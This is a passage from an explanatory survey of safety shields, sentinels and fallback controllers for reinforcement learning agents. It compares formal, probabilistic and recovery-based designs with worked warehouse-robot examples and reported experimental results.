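2. The designer writes a second automaton, the abstraction, which describes what the environment might do. It works with coarse labels instead of full states, such as "oil to the east". The abstraction must include everything that can really happen, but it may also include things that cannot.
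3. A program combines the two automata into a game. In each round, the environment picks the next label and the agent's side picks an action. The program finds the winning region W, which contains every state from which the agent's side can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does within the abstraction.
4. The program produces the shield, a machine that keeps track of the game and outputs the permitted actions.

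If g is the current state of the game, l is the label just observed and δ(g, l, a) is the state of the game after action a, then

permitted(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }.

To find W, the program works backwards from the error states. It repeatedly adds every state in which the environment can answer each action with a move into the set collected so far, until there are none left to add. The collected states are the unsafe and doomed ones, and the rest form W. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the game.

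The automaton also gives the shield a memory. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, a robot was allowed to stand on a bomb for at most two steps in a row. To enforce this rule, a sentinel would need a step counter in its state, like the timer for the stove rule.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds after every switch. The shield, computed from a game with 602 states, prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. If nothing flows out, three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so a tank at 93 litres ends at 99, while a tank at 94 reaches the forbidden 100. At 94 litres, a sentinel that looked only one second ahead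 would predict a level of 96 and let the agent open the valve.

The proof shows that an agent under the shield never breaks the rule and always has at least one permitted action. It also shows that the shield blocks as little as possible. Whenever the shield blocks an action, that action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction, regardless of what the agent did next.

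Both results hold for the abstraction, which may not match the real tank. If the designer had assumed a maximum inflow of 4 litres a second to be safe, the shield would forbid opening the valve when the tank held more than 87 litres. It would still count as minimally interfering, even though many of its vetoes would be false blocks. If the designer had assumed a maximum of 1 litre a second, the shield would let the agent open the valve when the tank held 96 litres, and the tank could overflow.

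If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all such cases into a "paradise state", from which the shield can never lose, so it permits every action from then on. If a warehouse abstraction states that the robot moves exactly one cell at a time, a single slide of two cells could end the protection. An engineer could connect the paradise state to an alarm, since reaching it would prove that the abstraction was wrong.

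Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simulations of robots in two grids, a car and the tank, and in the submarine game Seaquest. None of the shielded agents broke the rules, and they performed at least as well as the unshielded ones. The shields for the grids, the car and the tank took two seconds or less to compute. However, the grid shields used exact models, and the Seaquest shield read its inputs directly from the simulator, so the tests didn't cover mistakes in perception.

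### Before the agent's choice or after it

A shield can act before the agent chooses, by listing the permitted actions, or afterward, by replacing a forbidden action with a permitted one. Alshiekh and colleagues call these two types preemptive and post-posed, while later work tends to use "pre-shield" and "post-shield". In cell 6 of the warehouse, a pre-shield offers the robot north, south, west and wait, and the robot picks one. A post-shield lets the robot propose moving east and then sends a different command to the motors.

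A pre-shield works only with an agent that can choose from a restricted list of actions. Several common learning methods have "masked" versions that take a list of forbidden actions as an extra input and let the agent make the final choice from the rest. The shield also has to check every available action, which is easy for five moves on a grid but not for motor commands that can take any value.

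A post-shield needs less cooperation from the agent. It works with an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy, and the agent doesn't need to know about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent can submit a ranked list of actions instead of one, so that the shield can pass the highest-ranked safe action. In their larger grid, only the agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best route.

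A shield, like a sentinel, can therefore supervise a hazard-unaware agent. But an agent that is still learning may need to observe the shield's state, because the proof that learning still converges under a shield assumes that it can. On the bomb grid, a robot that knows only its position cannot tell whether it has been on the bomb for one step or two, so the same command sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. The agent doesn't need this extra information if the rule depends only on the present label and the abstraction has no memory of its own.

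The pre-shield resembles the supervisor in supervisory control theory, an older field that deals with systems that change state in separate events. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar, 2022) applies this theory to learning agents. Its supervisor can disable an action but cannot force one, and it cannot control some events, such as breakdowns. The theory provides a test, before training, of whether a supervisor can enforce a given rule. A rule is enforceable if no uncontrollable event can turn a permitted sequence of actions into a forbidden one.

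In Raman and colleagues' example, one robot must deliver each item to a buffer within five steps of picking it up. The buffer holds one item, and a second robot empties it. If the first robot picks up an item while the buffer is full and the second robot then breaks down, the delivery may be late. No supervisor can forbid the breakdown, so the five-step rule fails the test. The closest rule a supervisor can enforce is that the first robot must not pick up an item until the buffer is empty.

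### Shields that allow some risk

A shield with an absolute guarantee treats an unlikely event the same way as a likely one. If a gust of wind could conceivably push a drone into a building, the shield keeps the drone away from the building. If a sensor could fail at any moment, there may be no winning region. Probabilistic shields avoid this problem by using a model with probabilities and blocking only actions that are too risky.

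*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents TempestPy, a software toolkit that computes such shields. It defines the risk of an action a in a state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and p(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′ in the remaining h − 1 steps. The shield permits the action if this risk is at most a threshold δ. TempestPy calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and stores the results. One example in the paper uses a horizon of 15 steps and a threshold of 0.05.

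Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a relative threshold instead. Their shield permits an action if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ lowest risk of any action in s.

Here a higher δ makes the shield stricter, whereas in TempestPy it makes the shield more lenient. With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0, every action passes. With δ = 0.5, an action passes if it is at most twice as risky as the safest one.

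The two rules can permit different actions in the same situation. Suppose a forklift is approaching, and the robot's three possible moves have collision risks of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40. An absolute threshold of 0.05 rules out all three, so TempestPy falls back on the least risky. The relative rule with δ = 0.5 permits the first two, because neither risk is more than twice the lowest. At the thin film of oil in cell 6, however, a turn north has a risk of 0.03 and waiting has none. The relative rule then blocks the turn for any δ above zero, because any multiple of zero is still zero. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ when an agent stops making progress, but here the robot could turn north only once δ reached zero, and the shield would then also permit driving into the oil.

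Jansen and colleagues tested their shields in a simulated warehouse, where a forklift had to collect packages and deliver them to an exit while avoiding other forklifts. They estimated how the other forklifts behave by watching them in small training layouts, counting how often each one took each corridor, and using these frequencies as probabilities. The shield looked ten steps ahead and was active only at the crossings closest to the exit, where traffic was heaviest.

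| Crossings with a shield | Average score in training | Share of episodes completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 16% |
| 2 | −27.6 | 31% |
| 8 | 420 | 71% |

Shielding more than eight crossings made little further difference. Almost 30 per cent of episodes still failed, so a ten-step probabilistic shield offers much weaker protection than the absolute guarantee of the original design.

The researchers also applied the method to Pac-Man. Safety there doesn't depend on which dots are left in the maze, so they left the dots out of the model, which reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². Even so, the largest maze took about five and a half hours on a single processor core, and no agent completed it during training, with or without a shield. With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded.

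A probabilistic guarantee depends on the model, the horizon and the assumption that the agent will behave as safely as possible after each action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent whose probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must be at most 10 per cent. Suppose that a risky action has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a bad state and a safe action has none. The shield permits the risky action at every step, because the risk from that step on is only 10 per cent if the agent takes only safe actions afterwards. If the agent takes the risky action all four times, the probability of reaching a bad state is 34 per cent, even though the shield applied its threshold correctly each time.

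A shield could prevent this by keeping track of the risks that the agent has already taken, but it would then restrict the agent because of earlier risks that turned out well. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* describes how to build a shield with a bound on the total risk. The method starts with a safe shield and considers extra choices one at a time, each for a particular history of states and actions. Two shields that are safe separately may be unsafe when combined, so the method recalculates the total risk after each addition and keeps the new choice only if the whole shield is still safe. The process approaches a shield to which nothing more can be added, but may not reach it in a finite number of steps.

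Allowing a little risk can also help an agent learn. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated drone that delivered a package in wind. With a risk threshold of zero, the drone had to fly all the way around a building and earned a lower reward. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 over 20 steps, it could fly between the buildings, keeping slightly farther from the walls, and it learned faster than both the zero-risk drone and an unshielded one.

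### The warehouse robot with a shield

To shield the warehouse robot, a designer writes the rule "never stand on an oily cell" and an abstraction. In the abstraction, each move takes the robot one cell in the chosen direction, and only cell 7 is oily. The robot can wait on any dry cell forever, so W contains all the dry cells. The program then stores the permitted moves.

| Robot's cell | Permitted moves |
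|---|---|
| 5 | All |
| 6 | North, south, west, wait |
| 8 | North, south, east, wait |
| The cell north of 7 | North, east, west, wait |

When the robot proposes moving east from cell 6, a post-shield looks up cell 6 and replaces the move. The sentinel instead uses the latest camera image to predict that the robot would stand in the oil on cell 7, and vetoes the move. As long as the spill stays where it is, the robot's visible behavior is the same under either supervisor.

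Suppose someone mops cell 7, and a drum leaks oil onto cell 9. The robot sets off from cell 6 for the loading dock at cell 10. The shield still blocks the move east and sends the robot on the detour, which brings it back to the lane at cell 8. There the table permits moving east, and the robot drives into the oil on cell 9. On one trip, the outdated shield has blocked a safe move and missed a hazard. The sentinel lets the robot drive through cell 7 to cell 8 and stops it there, because the camera shows where the oil is now.

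This comparison is unfair to shields, since a competent designer would know that spills move. The simplest remedy is to recompute the shield. On a small floor this could take a couple of seconds, and the robot can wait. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) points out that the delay could be fatal in larger systems and for vehicles that cannot stop at once. Its dynamic shields are prepared in advance for a family of possible safety rules, and a fast procedure adapts them when the actual rule becomes known. The paper tests them on a simulated robot that discovers new obstacles as it moves through unknown territory.

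The designer could also include the oil's position in the model. On a floor of 100 cells with exactly one oily cell, there are 10,000 combinations of robot and oil positions. If any set of cells can be oily, there are about 10³², far too many to store in a table.

A better choice of labels avoids this growth. Suppose the camera reports only whether there is oil directly north, south, east or west of the robot. There are 16 possible reports, and the shield lets the robot wait or move in any clear direction. This small shield works for any number of spills anywhere on the floor. Similarly, Alshiekh and colleagues gave the shield for their simulated car only a report of which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall.

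A shield can therefore react to the present situation even though all the calculation happened earlier. It can handle only the changes its designer allowed for in the abstraction. In the four-direction shield, the designer assumed that oil never flows into the robot's own cell. If the abstraction allowed oil to appear under the robot at any moment, the environment could always win, and no shield would exist.

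The table compares the designs in their usual forms.

| | Formal shield | Probabilistic shield | Sentinel with a learned world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the work is done | Before the agent starts, followed by a quick look-up at each step | Usually before the agent starts | At each step |
| What the designer must know beforehand | A written rule and a model that includes everything the environment can do | A written rule and a model with probabilities | A definition of unsafe states and enough recorded experience to train the world model |
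| Guarantee | The agent never breaks the rule if the environment fits the abstraction | The risk of each permitted action is within the threshold, if the model is right and the agent then acts as safely as possible | None for the real environment, only an estimate that depends on the world model |
| Response to change | Handles changes that the abstraction includes, and otherwise needs a new computation | The same, but the designer can change the threshold at any time | Handles changes that its sensors record and its world model can predict |
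| What the agent must support | A menu of actions if the shield comes first, or nothing if it comes afterwards | The same | Usually nothing |

Errors in perception affect all three columns. If the camera wrongly shows cell 9 as dry, the shield looks up the wrong entry in its table and the sentinel starts its prediction from the wrong state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) addresses this with a shield that receives a set of states the agent might be in and returns a set of permitted actions. Its table grows exponentially with the number of classes the perception system can distinguish. Ten classes allow 1,023 sets, and 20 allow more than a million. The paper therefore recommends computing the entries at run time, only for the sets that occur. Even then, the designer needs a mathematical model of the part of the environment that matters for safety.

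### Systems that do not fit the distinction

The contrast between calculating in advance and predicting at run time is less clear in practice, because some shields do most of their computation while the agent is acting.

*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) and *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describe shields that calculate risks between one decision and the next. For example, while a robot drives down a corridor, the shield works out the risk of every turn at the next crossing, taking into account all the movements that other vehicles might make in the meantime. The robot then doesn't have to wait when it arrives. Because the shield analyses only the crossings that the robot reaches, it is usable in large or changing environments. Its timing resembles a sentinel's, but it uses a formal model and evaluates every option, while a typical sentinel starts from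 the one action that the agent has proposed.

Other shields get some of their information at run time. The monitors in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* contain bounds on quantities that the designer doesn't know exactly, such as how well a vehicle grips the road. An inference module tightens these bounds as observations come in, and the safety proof holds as long as the bounds are correct. The definition of safety has to stay fixed while the monitor runs. A warehouse robot with such a monitor could start out very cautious on an unfamiliar floor and drive closer to obstacles once it had measured its braking distance, but nobody could extend its safety rule to cover oil while it was running.

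*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) removes the need to write an abstraction. Its shield learns an automaton from the agent's experience and merges observations that tend to have similar consequences, so that what it learns in one situation can apply in another. The agent made far fewer unsafe moves in training. But an abstraction learned from experience can leave out events that have not happened yet, and the original proof requires it to include everything that can happen.

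The latent shield of He and colleagues goes further, using a learned world model to simulate possible futures each time the agent proposes an action. It is therefore a sentinel, though they call it a shield. He and colleagues state that it approximately satisfies a safety condition within the learned model, and that safety in the real environment depends on how faithful the model is to that environment.

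TempestPy, by contrast, finishes all its risk calculations before training, so it doesn't need to predict anything while the agent acts. At run time, a function written by the user translates each observation into a state of the model, and the shield looks up the stored risks. If the environment includes an opponent, TempestPy can assume the opponent will make the worst possible moves instead of using probabilities. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The agent with a zero-risk shield soon learned to reach the goal and avoided the opponent, while the unshielded agent kept getting caught throughout training. The toolkit currently lists every state of the model separately, which limits it to small problems.

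*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) presents ADVICE, a system that learns from accidents and uses neither a written model nor a prediction of the next state.

1. The agent trains without protection for about 1,000 episodes. An action gets the label "unsafe" if it leads straight to a collision and "safe" if it completes all or part of the task. The first action of each episode also counts as safe, and ADVICE discards most other actions as inconclusive.
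2. A neural network learns to turn each pair of state and action into a short code, so that pairs with the same label have similar codes and pairs with different labels have dissimilar ones.
3. When the agent proposes an action, ADVICE finds the five labelled examples with the most similar codes. In the standard setting, it lets the action through if at least four of them are safe.
4. Otherwise it tests a range of alternatives and chooses the one with the highest expected reward among those it classifies as safe. If it finds none, the agent's original action goes ahead.

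ADVICE also adjusts its strictness. It compares the share of accidents in the last three episodes with the share in the last 25. If accidents have clearly become more frequent, it requires one more safe neighbour, up to all five. If they have become rarer, it requires one fewer, down to three.

In simulated navigation tasks, ADVICE roughly halved the number of safety violations compared with the strongest competing methods. Its agents took longer routes and earned less reward, though the difference nearly disappeared when all the agents had twice as much time. A shield trained on courses with random obstacles also cut violations by more than half on a different course. These results are useful for a designer who has no model of the environment and can tolerate 1,000 episodes with accidents, which in practice means a designer with a simulator.

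Solving the safety game for a formal shield traces an accident back to the last decision that could have prevented it, but ADVICE's labelling method has no equivalent step. In the braking example, the robot's fatal mistake is to hold its speed when it is 2.4 m from the wall. It then brakes until it crashes. ADVICE would label the final attempt to brake as unsafe and discard the decision to hold speed, made a second earlier. The system may still learn to keep its distance from walls because similar situations have similar codes, and Bethell and colleagues' agents did take a wide path around obstacles.

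### Differences of kind and of degree

Shields and sentinels differ by degree in when they calculate what is safe. The calculation can run months ahead, in the corridor before a crossing, or after the agent has proposed an action, and a sentinel with stored safety values also does most of it in advance. If a shield and a sentinel share an exact model, a definition of "unsafe" and an unlimited horizon, they permit exactly the same actions, because the states that pass the sentinel's test of having a safety value of zero or more are the same states that make up the shield's winning region. Shields and sentinels also differ by degree in how well they handle change, which depends on which changes the designer included in the model and which ones the sensors can detect.

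A post-shield and a sentinel both protect an agent that is unaware of the hazard, so the agent's ignorance doesn't distinguish the two designs. A sentinel that tested every available move could also give the agent a list of safe ones to choose from, as a pre-shield does.

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield can be proven to enforce a written safety rule, provided that a written model of the environment is accurate. An engineer can check both the rule and the model for mistakes before the robot moves. A supervisor with a learned world model has no list of assumptions to check, so the engineer has to rely on tests. It can still be the better choice, because an accurate learned model may prevent more accidents, even without a proof, than a shield proven correct for an inaccurate model.

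Unlike a formal shield or a sentinel, ADVICE never represents the consequences of an action. After a veto, it can show the engineer five similar past cases. A formal shield can show a sequence of events that leads to a violation, and a sentinel can show the state it predicted.

The names don't follow any of these distinctions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reserves "shield" for mechanisms with formal guarantees, which would exclude both latent shielding and ADVICE. Many researchers use the word for any component that blocks unsafe actions, and often treat "shield", "safety filter" and "supervisor" as interchangeable. A robot's "shield" may therefore be backed by a mathematical proof, or it may be a classifier trained on a thousand episodes of crashes.

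## What happens after an action is blocked

When a supervisor blocks an action, something must still determine what the agent does instead. For example, a robot driving at 2 m/s towards a wall 2.4 m away might propose to hold its speed. If the supervisor blocks this command and sends the motors no replacement, the robot may keep rolling and hit the wall after 1.2 seconds, just as it would if the supervisor had approved the command.

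Whether doing nothing is safe depends on the machine, so the designer has to choose what the machine does after an action is blocked. The robot on the grid of cells could wait, but a drone that stops its motors falls. Phan and colleagues tested a supervisor on the controller of an artificial pancreas, where withholding insulin is also a treatment decision.

| Response | What happens to the robot 2.4 m from the wall | Drawback |
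|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent for another action | The robot proposes again, and the sentinel checks again | Each round takes time, and a policy without randomness repeats its answer |
| Substitute a safe action | The sentinel sends "brake" for half a second | The substitute may do nothing for the task |
| Move to the nearest safe action | The robot brakes at 0.57 m/s², just hard enough to keep room to stop | The safety margin disappears |
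| Hand over to a fallback policy | The brakes stay on until the robot stands still, 0.4 m from the wall | The agent loses control for several steps |
| Stop and call a person | The robot stops, and an operator decides how it continues | Stopping must be safe, and somebody must be available |

The nearest safe action is the one that differs least from the agent's proposal, so it usually disturbs the task least. Choosing it requires actions that can vary in strength, such as braking. For example, a robot might brake gently for half a second, until it has exactly its stopping distance left, and then have to brake fully. A supervisor that always makes the smallest correction can therefore keep a system at the edge of safety, where a small error in the model can cause a crash.

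Asking a person what to do usually has to be the last step. The human overseers in *Trial without Error* needed about 0.8 seconds to judge one situation in Pong. In that time the robot travels 1.6 m and can no longer stop in time, so it has to brake before it asks for help.

### The Simplex architecture

The oldest complete answer is the Simplex architecture of Sha and colleagues, which predates shields for learning agents. It has three parts. An advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has verified that it is safe. A simple baseline controller, such as the brakes of Phan and colleagues' rover, serves as the fallback policy, and engineers have verified it for its recoverable region, R. A decision module switches from the advanced controller to the baseline controller if

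f(s, a) ∉ R,

that is, if the proposed action would take the system out of that region.

The switch acts while the baseline controller can still take over, so engineers need to verify only the baseline controller and the switch, even if the advanced controller is a neural network that nobody understands.

Phan and colleagues list three ways to make the check. If the outcome of an action is certain, the decision module can simulate one step. If it is uncertain, the module can compute every state the system might reach in one step. The crudest method ignores which action was proposed and shrinks R by the largest change any action could cause. At 2 m/s, the warehouse robot can lose at most 1 m of its margin in half a second, so with this method the module overrides the robot whenever its margin is below 1 m. The robot in front of the wall has a margin of 0.4 m, so the module would override it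 even if it had proposed to brake.

In the original design, once the baseline controller takes over, it keeps control permanently. This is safe, but a robot that brakes once never delivers its box. The architecture also needs a fallback that engineers can verify. Engineers can verify braking with the stopping-distance formula, but no such formula exists for pulling one block out of a pile without toppling the others.

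### Learning how to recover

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, replace the verified fallback with a learned one. They train a task policy only for reward and a recovery policy only to reduce risk. A safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if s violates a safety rule and 0 otherwise, E is the average over possible next states and actions, and γ is a discount factor. If Q exceeds a threshold ε, the recovery policy acts in place of the task policy.

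The discount γ and the threshold ε determine how early the recovery policy takes over. With γ = 0.9, a violation that is certain to happen scores 0.28 when it is 12 steps away and 0.31 when it is 11 steps away. With ε = 0.3, the supervisor would therefore first intervene at 11 steps.

The critic and the recovery policy learn from staged accidents before the agent starts work. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent in different places and drove it at the nearest obstacle. For the pile of blocks, they moved a robot arm towards its target and added random errors so that it would topple something. They recorded 20,000 steps for this task, although 1,000 were enough for good results. Performance was much worse without the staged accidents.

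The researchers compared their method with five others that train a single policy for both reward and safety. They measured

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

and report a ratio 2 to 20 times as high as that of the next best method across six simulated tasks. On a real surgical research robot, which had to guide its tip past obstacles using camera images, the ratio was three times as high. The physical test had only three runs per method. The ratio can also hide the number of accidents, since 99 successes with 9 violations score the same as 999 successes with 99.

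In most tasks, the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to escape it or had started too late. In the experiments with blocks, the recovery policy worked much better when it simulated several actions ahead in a learned model than when a network chose the action directly. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic. They give no formal guarantee. They suggest that where recovery is too hard to learn, the critic's warning could be used to call a person instead.

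### A recovery shield with a guarantee

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) keeps a trusted fallback but uses a learned model of how the system moves. The model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction with an estimate of its uncertainty, which is large where the model has little data.

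1. It predicts the result of the agent's action, then the results of up to N further steps under the fallback policy.
2. It draws an ellipsoid around each predicted state, large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability.
3. It checks that every ellipsoid lies within the safe states and that the last one lies in an invariant set, a region that the fallback policy never leaves.
4. If both checks succeed, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy acts.

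Suppose the shield predicts that a robot will stop 0.40 m from a wall, and the designer allows a risk of 0.0001 per step. The shield then subtracts 3.72 standard deviations from the predicted distance and checks whether the result is still safe. If the standard deviation is 0.05 m, the result is 0.21 m and the shield allows the action. If it is 0.12 m, the result is −0.05 m, so the shield blocks the action and the fallback policy brakes. More data can reduce the uncertainty and so allow the agent to take more actions.

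If the shield allows a risk of εₜ at step t, it guarantees a probability of at least 1 − Σεₜ of staying safe throughout. For 1,000 steps with a risk of 0.0001 each, that is at least 90 per cent. Calculating the ellipsoids directly takes no longer when the allowed risk is smaller, but random sampling quickly becomes impractical. To establish with 99 per cent confidence that the risk is at most 0.00001, the paper's sampling formula requires about 460,000 simulated futures per check, though the paper gives the figure as 46,000.

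The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The designer already has a fallback policy and its invariant set, and the system starts inside that set.
- The system responds smoothly to small changes, and outside disturbances stay within known limits.
- The Gaussian process estimates its own errors correctly.
- The true uncertainty is close to a normal distribution, so that the ellipsoids have the right shape.

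The third assumption failed early in training, when the model had little data, and the agents committed some violations. By the end of training, the measured probability of safety was 1.000 in all ten simulated tasks, averaged over five runs. The table shows three of these tasks, with the reward first and the probability of safety in brackets. Dynamic model predictive shielding had the advantage of an exact model and no disturbances. The two methods on the right have no fallback and only limit the average cost of violations.

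| Task | Gaussian process shield | Dynamic model predictive shielding | Constrained policy optimisation | PPO with an adjustable penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a weak car uphill without hitting a wall | 91.3 (1.000) | 81.2 (1.000) | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
| Steer round an awkwardly placed obstacle | 22.9 (1.000) | 20.2 (1.000) | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
| Move a cart at a set speed with a pole balanced on it | 30.7 (1.000) | 65.1 (1.000) | 152.0 (0.980) | 171.0 (0.811) |

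The cart test shows how much the shield can reduce performance, and the test on a simulated hopping robot shows an extreme case. The shield intervened at all 1,000 steps, so the learned policy never acted. The robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright but none for hopping forward. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method depends on the quality of the fallback policy and the size of its invariant set, and large invariant sets are still hard to verify for complicated robots.

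### Learning when to take over

In Recovery RL and the Gaussian process shield, the designer sets the threshold for a takeover. In *DESTA*, Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023) train a Safety Agent that learns this threshold. The Task Agent proposes an action, the Safety Agent proposes an alternative, and a third learned policy decides between them. The Safety Agent receives no task reward. At each step, it loses points for any safety violation and a fixed number of points, c, if it takes over.

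A takeover is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the expected penalty for future violations by more than c, the penalty for a takeover. If the penalty is 100 points for a violation and 2 for a takeover, a single takeover is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a violation by more than 2 percentage points. The designer still controls how cautious the system is, but does so by setting the penalty for a takeover.

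Mguni and colleagues tested DESTA on a network of one-way routes. Reaching the goal earned 100 points and each step took away 5, but the shortest route crossed a zone where every stop had a 50 per cent chance of a 100-point safety penalty. DESTA learned the shortest safe route, which is worth 70 points, while the competing methods kept crossing the zone. The researchers also trained a Safety Agent around a policy that had been trained only for reward and drove through the zone. The combination reached the goal safely, so DESTA is another way to protect an agent that is unaware of hazards.

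In Frozen Lake, a grid with dangerous cells, the Safety Agent often intervened on the first move. Going right and going down could both lead to the goal, but going down led towards danger. The Safety Agent had learned to prevent a problem several moves ahead, although it had no model of the grid. It learned this from penalties for violations, so DESTA needs a training environment where accidents are acceptable.

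The paper proves that its learning rule converges in simple settings, including one with linear approximations of the values. In practice, training the values and the takeover rule together was unstable, so the researchers switched to a separately trained neural network for the takeover decision. The proofs do not cover such networks.

### A response that grows with the risk

*Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology (Chen and Nan, 2026), describes a supervisor with milder options than a takeover, which is a drastic response to a small danger. The supervisor protects a fixed policy, and its critic has two outputs, one for the risk of collision and one for less immediate danger, such as moving quickly towards an obstacle.

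1. If the robot is not moving towards the nearest obstacle, its action goes ahead.
2. If the robot is very close to an obstacle and the collision risk is high, a recovery policy takes over. It adds a correction to the robot's proposal and does not replace the proposal entirely.
3. If the risk is moderate, or two copies of the critic disagree strongly, the supervisor searches for a safer action close to the original.
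4. The supervisor uses the new action only if it lowers the estimated collision risk by a set amount. Otherwise the original action goes ahead.

All the tests were simulations. The collision rate in the table is the share of episodes with at least one collision.

| Task | Collision rate, no supervisor | Collision rate, supervised | Task success, no supervisor | Task success, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
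| Medium maze | 58.7% | 29.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| Large maze | 65.3% | 41.3% | 82.0% | 81.3% |
| Robot arm reaches past an obstacle | 70% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Robot arm carries an object over a wall | 94.0% | 13.3% | 90.0% | 95.3% |

The supervisor made the robots much safer without noticeably reducing their success, but one robot still collided in two of every five trips through a maze, which is too often for use in a warehouse. Each result for the robot arms also comes from a single training run.

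Chen and Nan also tried Recovery RL on the task with the wall. With a risk threshold of 0.5, only 6 per cent of episodes had a collision, but the arm never completed the task. With a threshold of 0.8, it completed the task in 92 per cent of episodes but collided in 97 per cent. These figures come from their own implementation, which may not show Recovery RL at its best. They still illustrate how much results can depend on one threshold when a supervisor can only take over completely or not intervene at all.

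Adding small corrections to takeovers raised the number of collision-free episodes with the wall from 108 to 130 out of 150, and reduced takeovers from 12.6 to 10.8 per episode. Task success was the same.

Successful interventions can distort the critic's later training. When the supervisor prevents a collision, the data show a dangerous situation that ended harmlessly. Chen and Nan warn that the critic may gradually learn to underestimate the danger of such situations, much as a disease may look mild in hospital records because patients were treated.

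### When no acceptable action remains

A supervisor may reject an action and then find no better one. Chen and Nan's supervisor lets the original action through if no small correction helps enough and the conditions for a takeover do not hold. ADVICE and the Atari shield also return control to the agent when they find no safe alternative. This lets the agent keep acting, but the agent then carries out an action that the supervisor has just rejected as dangerous.

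When no safe action remains, it is usually better to choose the least harmful one. The robot that is 1.4 m from the wall at 2 m/s will hit it whatever it does, but braking reduces the impact energy by about 70 per cent compared with holding its speed. To make this choice, the supervisor needs a measure of how bad each outcome is, not just whether it is safe. It must also rank the actions correctly, which the learned critics in Bolla's experiments did poorly.

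Simplex and the Gaussian process shield try to keep a safe retreat available. If a proposed action fails the check, the system follows the retreat that the supervisor checked one step earlier. This retreat can still fail if something happens that the model excludes, such as a forklift pulling out in front of the braking robot.

### When the agent and the fallback undo each other's moves

The warehouse robot can get stuck in the same way as the agent in Goodall and Belardinelli's 2024 work, which kept steering toward its goal while a safety policy kept braking. Suppose the fallback policy always moves the robot one cell away from the oil on cell 7. Each time the robot proposes moving east from cell 6, the fallback policy moves it west to cell 5, and the robot then returns to cell 6 and tries again.

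One remedy is to make it harder for the agent to regain control. Phan and colleagues propose returning control only if the system is at least a set distance from the states where the switch would act, or if a simulation shows that the agent would not trigger the switch again within a set number of steps. Both conditions prevent rapid switching, but they do not resolve the conflict in the warehouse, because the robot still chooses the route through the oil. If the simulation covers three moves, the robot regains control in cell 3, drives to cell 6 and is blocked again, which only makes the loop longer.

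The loop ends only if the agent's policy changes. In Phan and colleagues' design, the agent keeps proposing actions while the fallback policy is in control. A simulator predicts what each proposed action would have done, and the agent receives a penalty for those from which the fallback could not have recovered. The agent can therefore learn from its mistakes without carrying them out.

An experiment with a simulated pendulum shows why the penalty matters. Some agents trained on the safe actions that the supervisor substituted for theirs. Others received a penalty for proposing an unsafe action, and the supervisor then ended the attempt safely. After a million training steps, Phan and colleagues tested the agents from 1,000 starting positions. The agents trained on substitutes proposed an unrecoverable action in every test, after about 15 steps on average. The penalised agents never did so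 and completed all 500 steps each time. The result was the same for two learning algorithms.

When a recovery action replaces the action that the task policy proposed, Thananjeyan and colleagues record the proposed action with the recovery action's result, as if the proposal had caused it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead recommends crediting the action that the system carried out. But when Thananjeyan and colleagues left out their relabelling, their agent rarely completed its task.

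The warehouse loop suggests why relabelling can work. The detour from cell 6 is worth 44 points. If the robot proposes moving east, the fallback policy moves it to cell 5. The robot loses one point on that move and another when it returns, so the proposal is worth at most 42. Once the robot has tried both options, it prefers the detour. If the lost points were credited to moving west instead, the robot's estimate for moving east would stay at 46.

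A penalty for predicted danger, as in Goodall and Belardinelli's 2024 shield, also reduces the conflict but can make the agent overly cautious. On one of their harder courses, agents with the shield and the simplest penalty committed 43 per cent fewer violations than unshielded agents with an adjustable penalty, but earned a third less reward. Their 2026 shield removes part of the incentive for conflict during simulated practice by ending any run that breaks a safety rule, so the agent receives no reward after that point.

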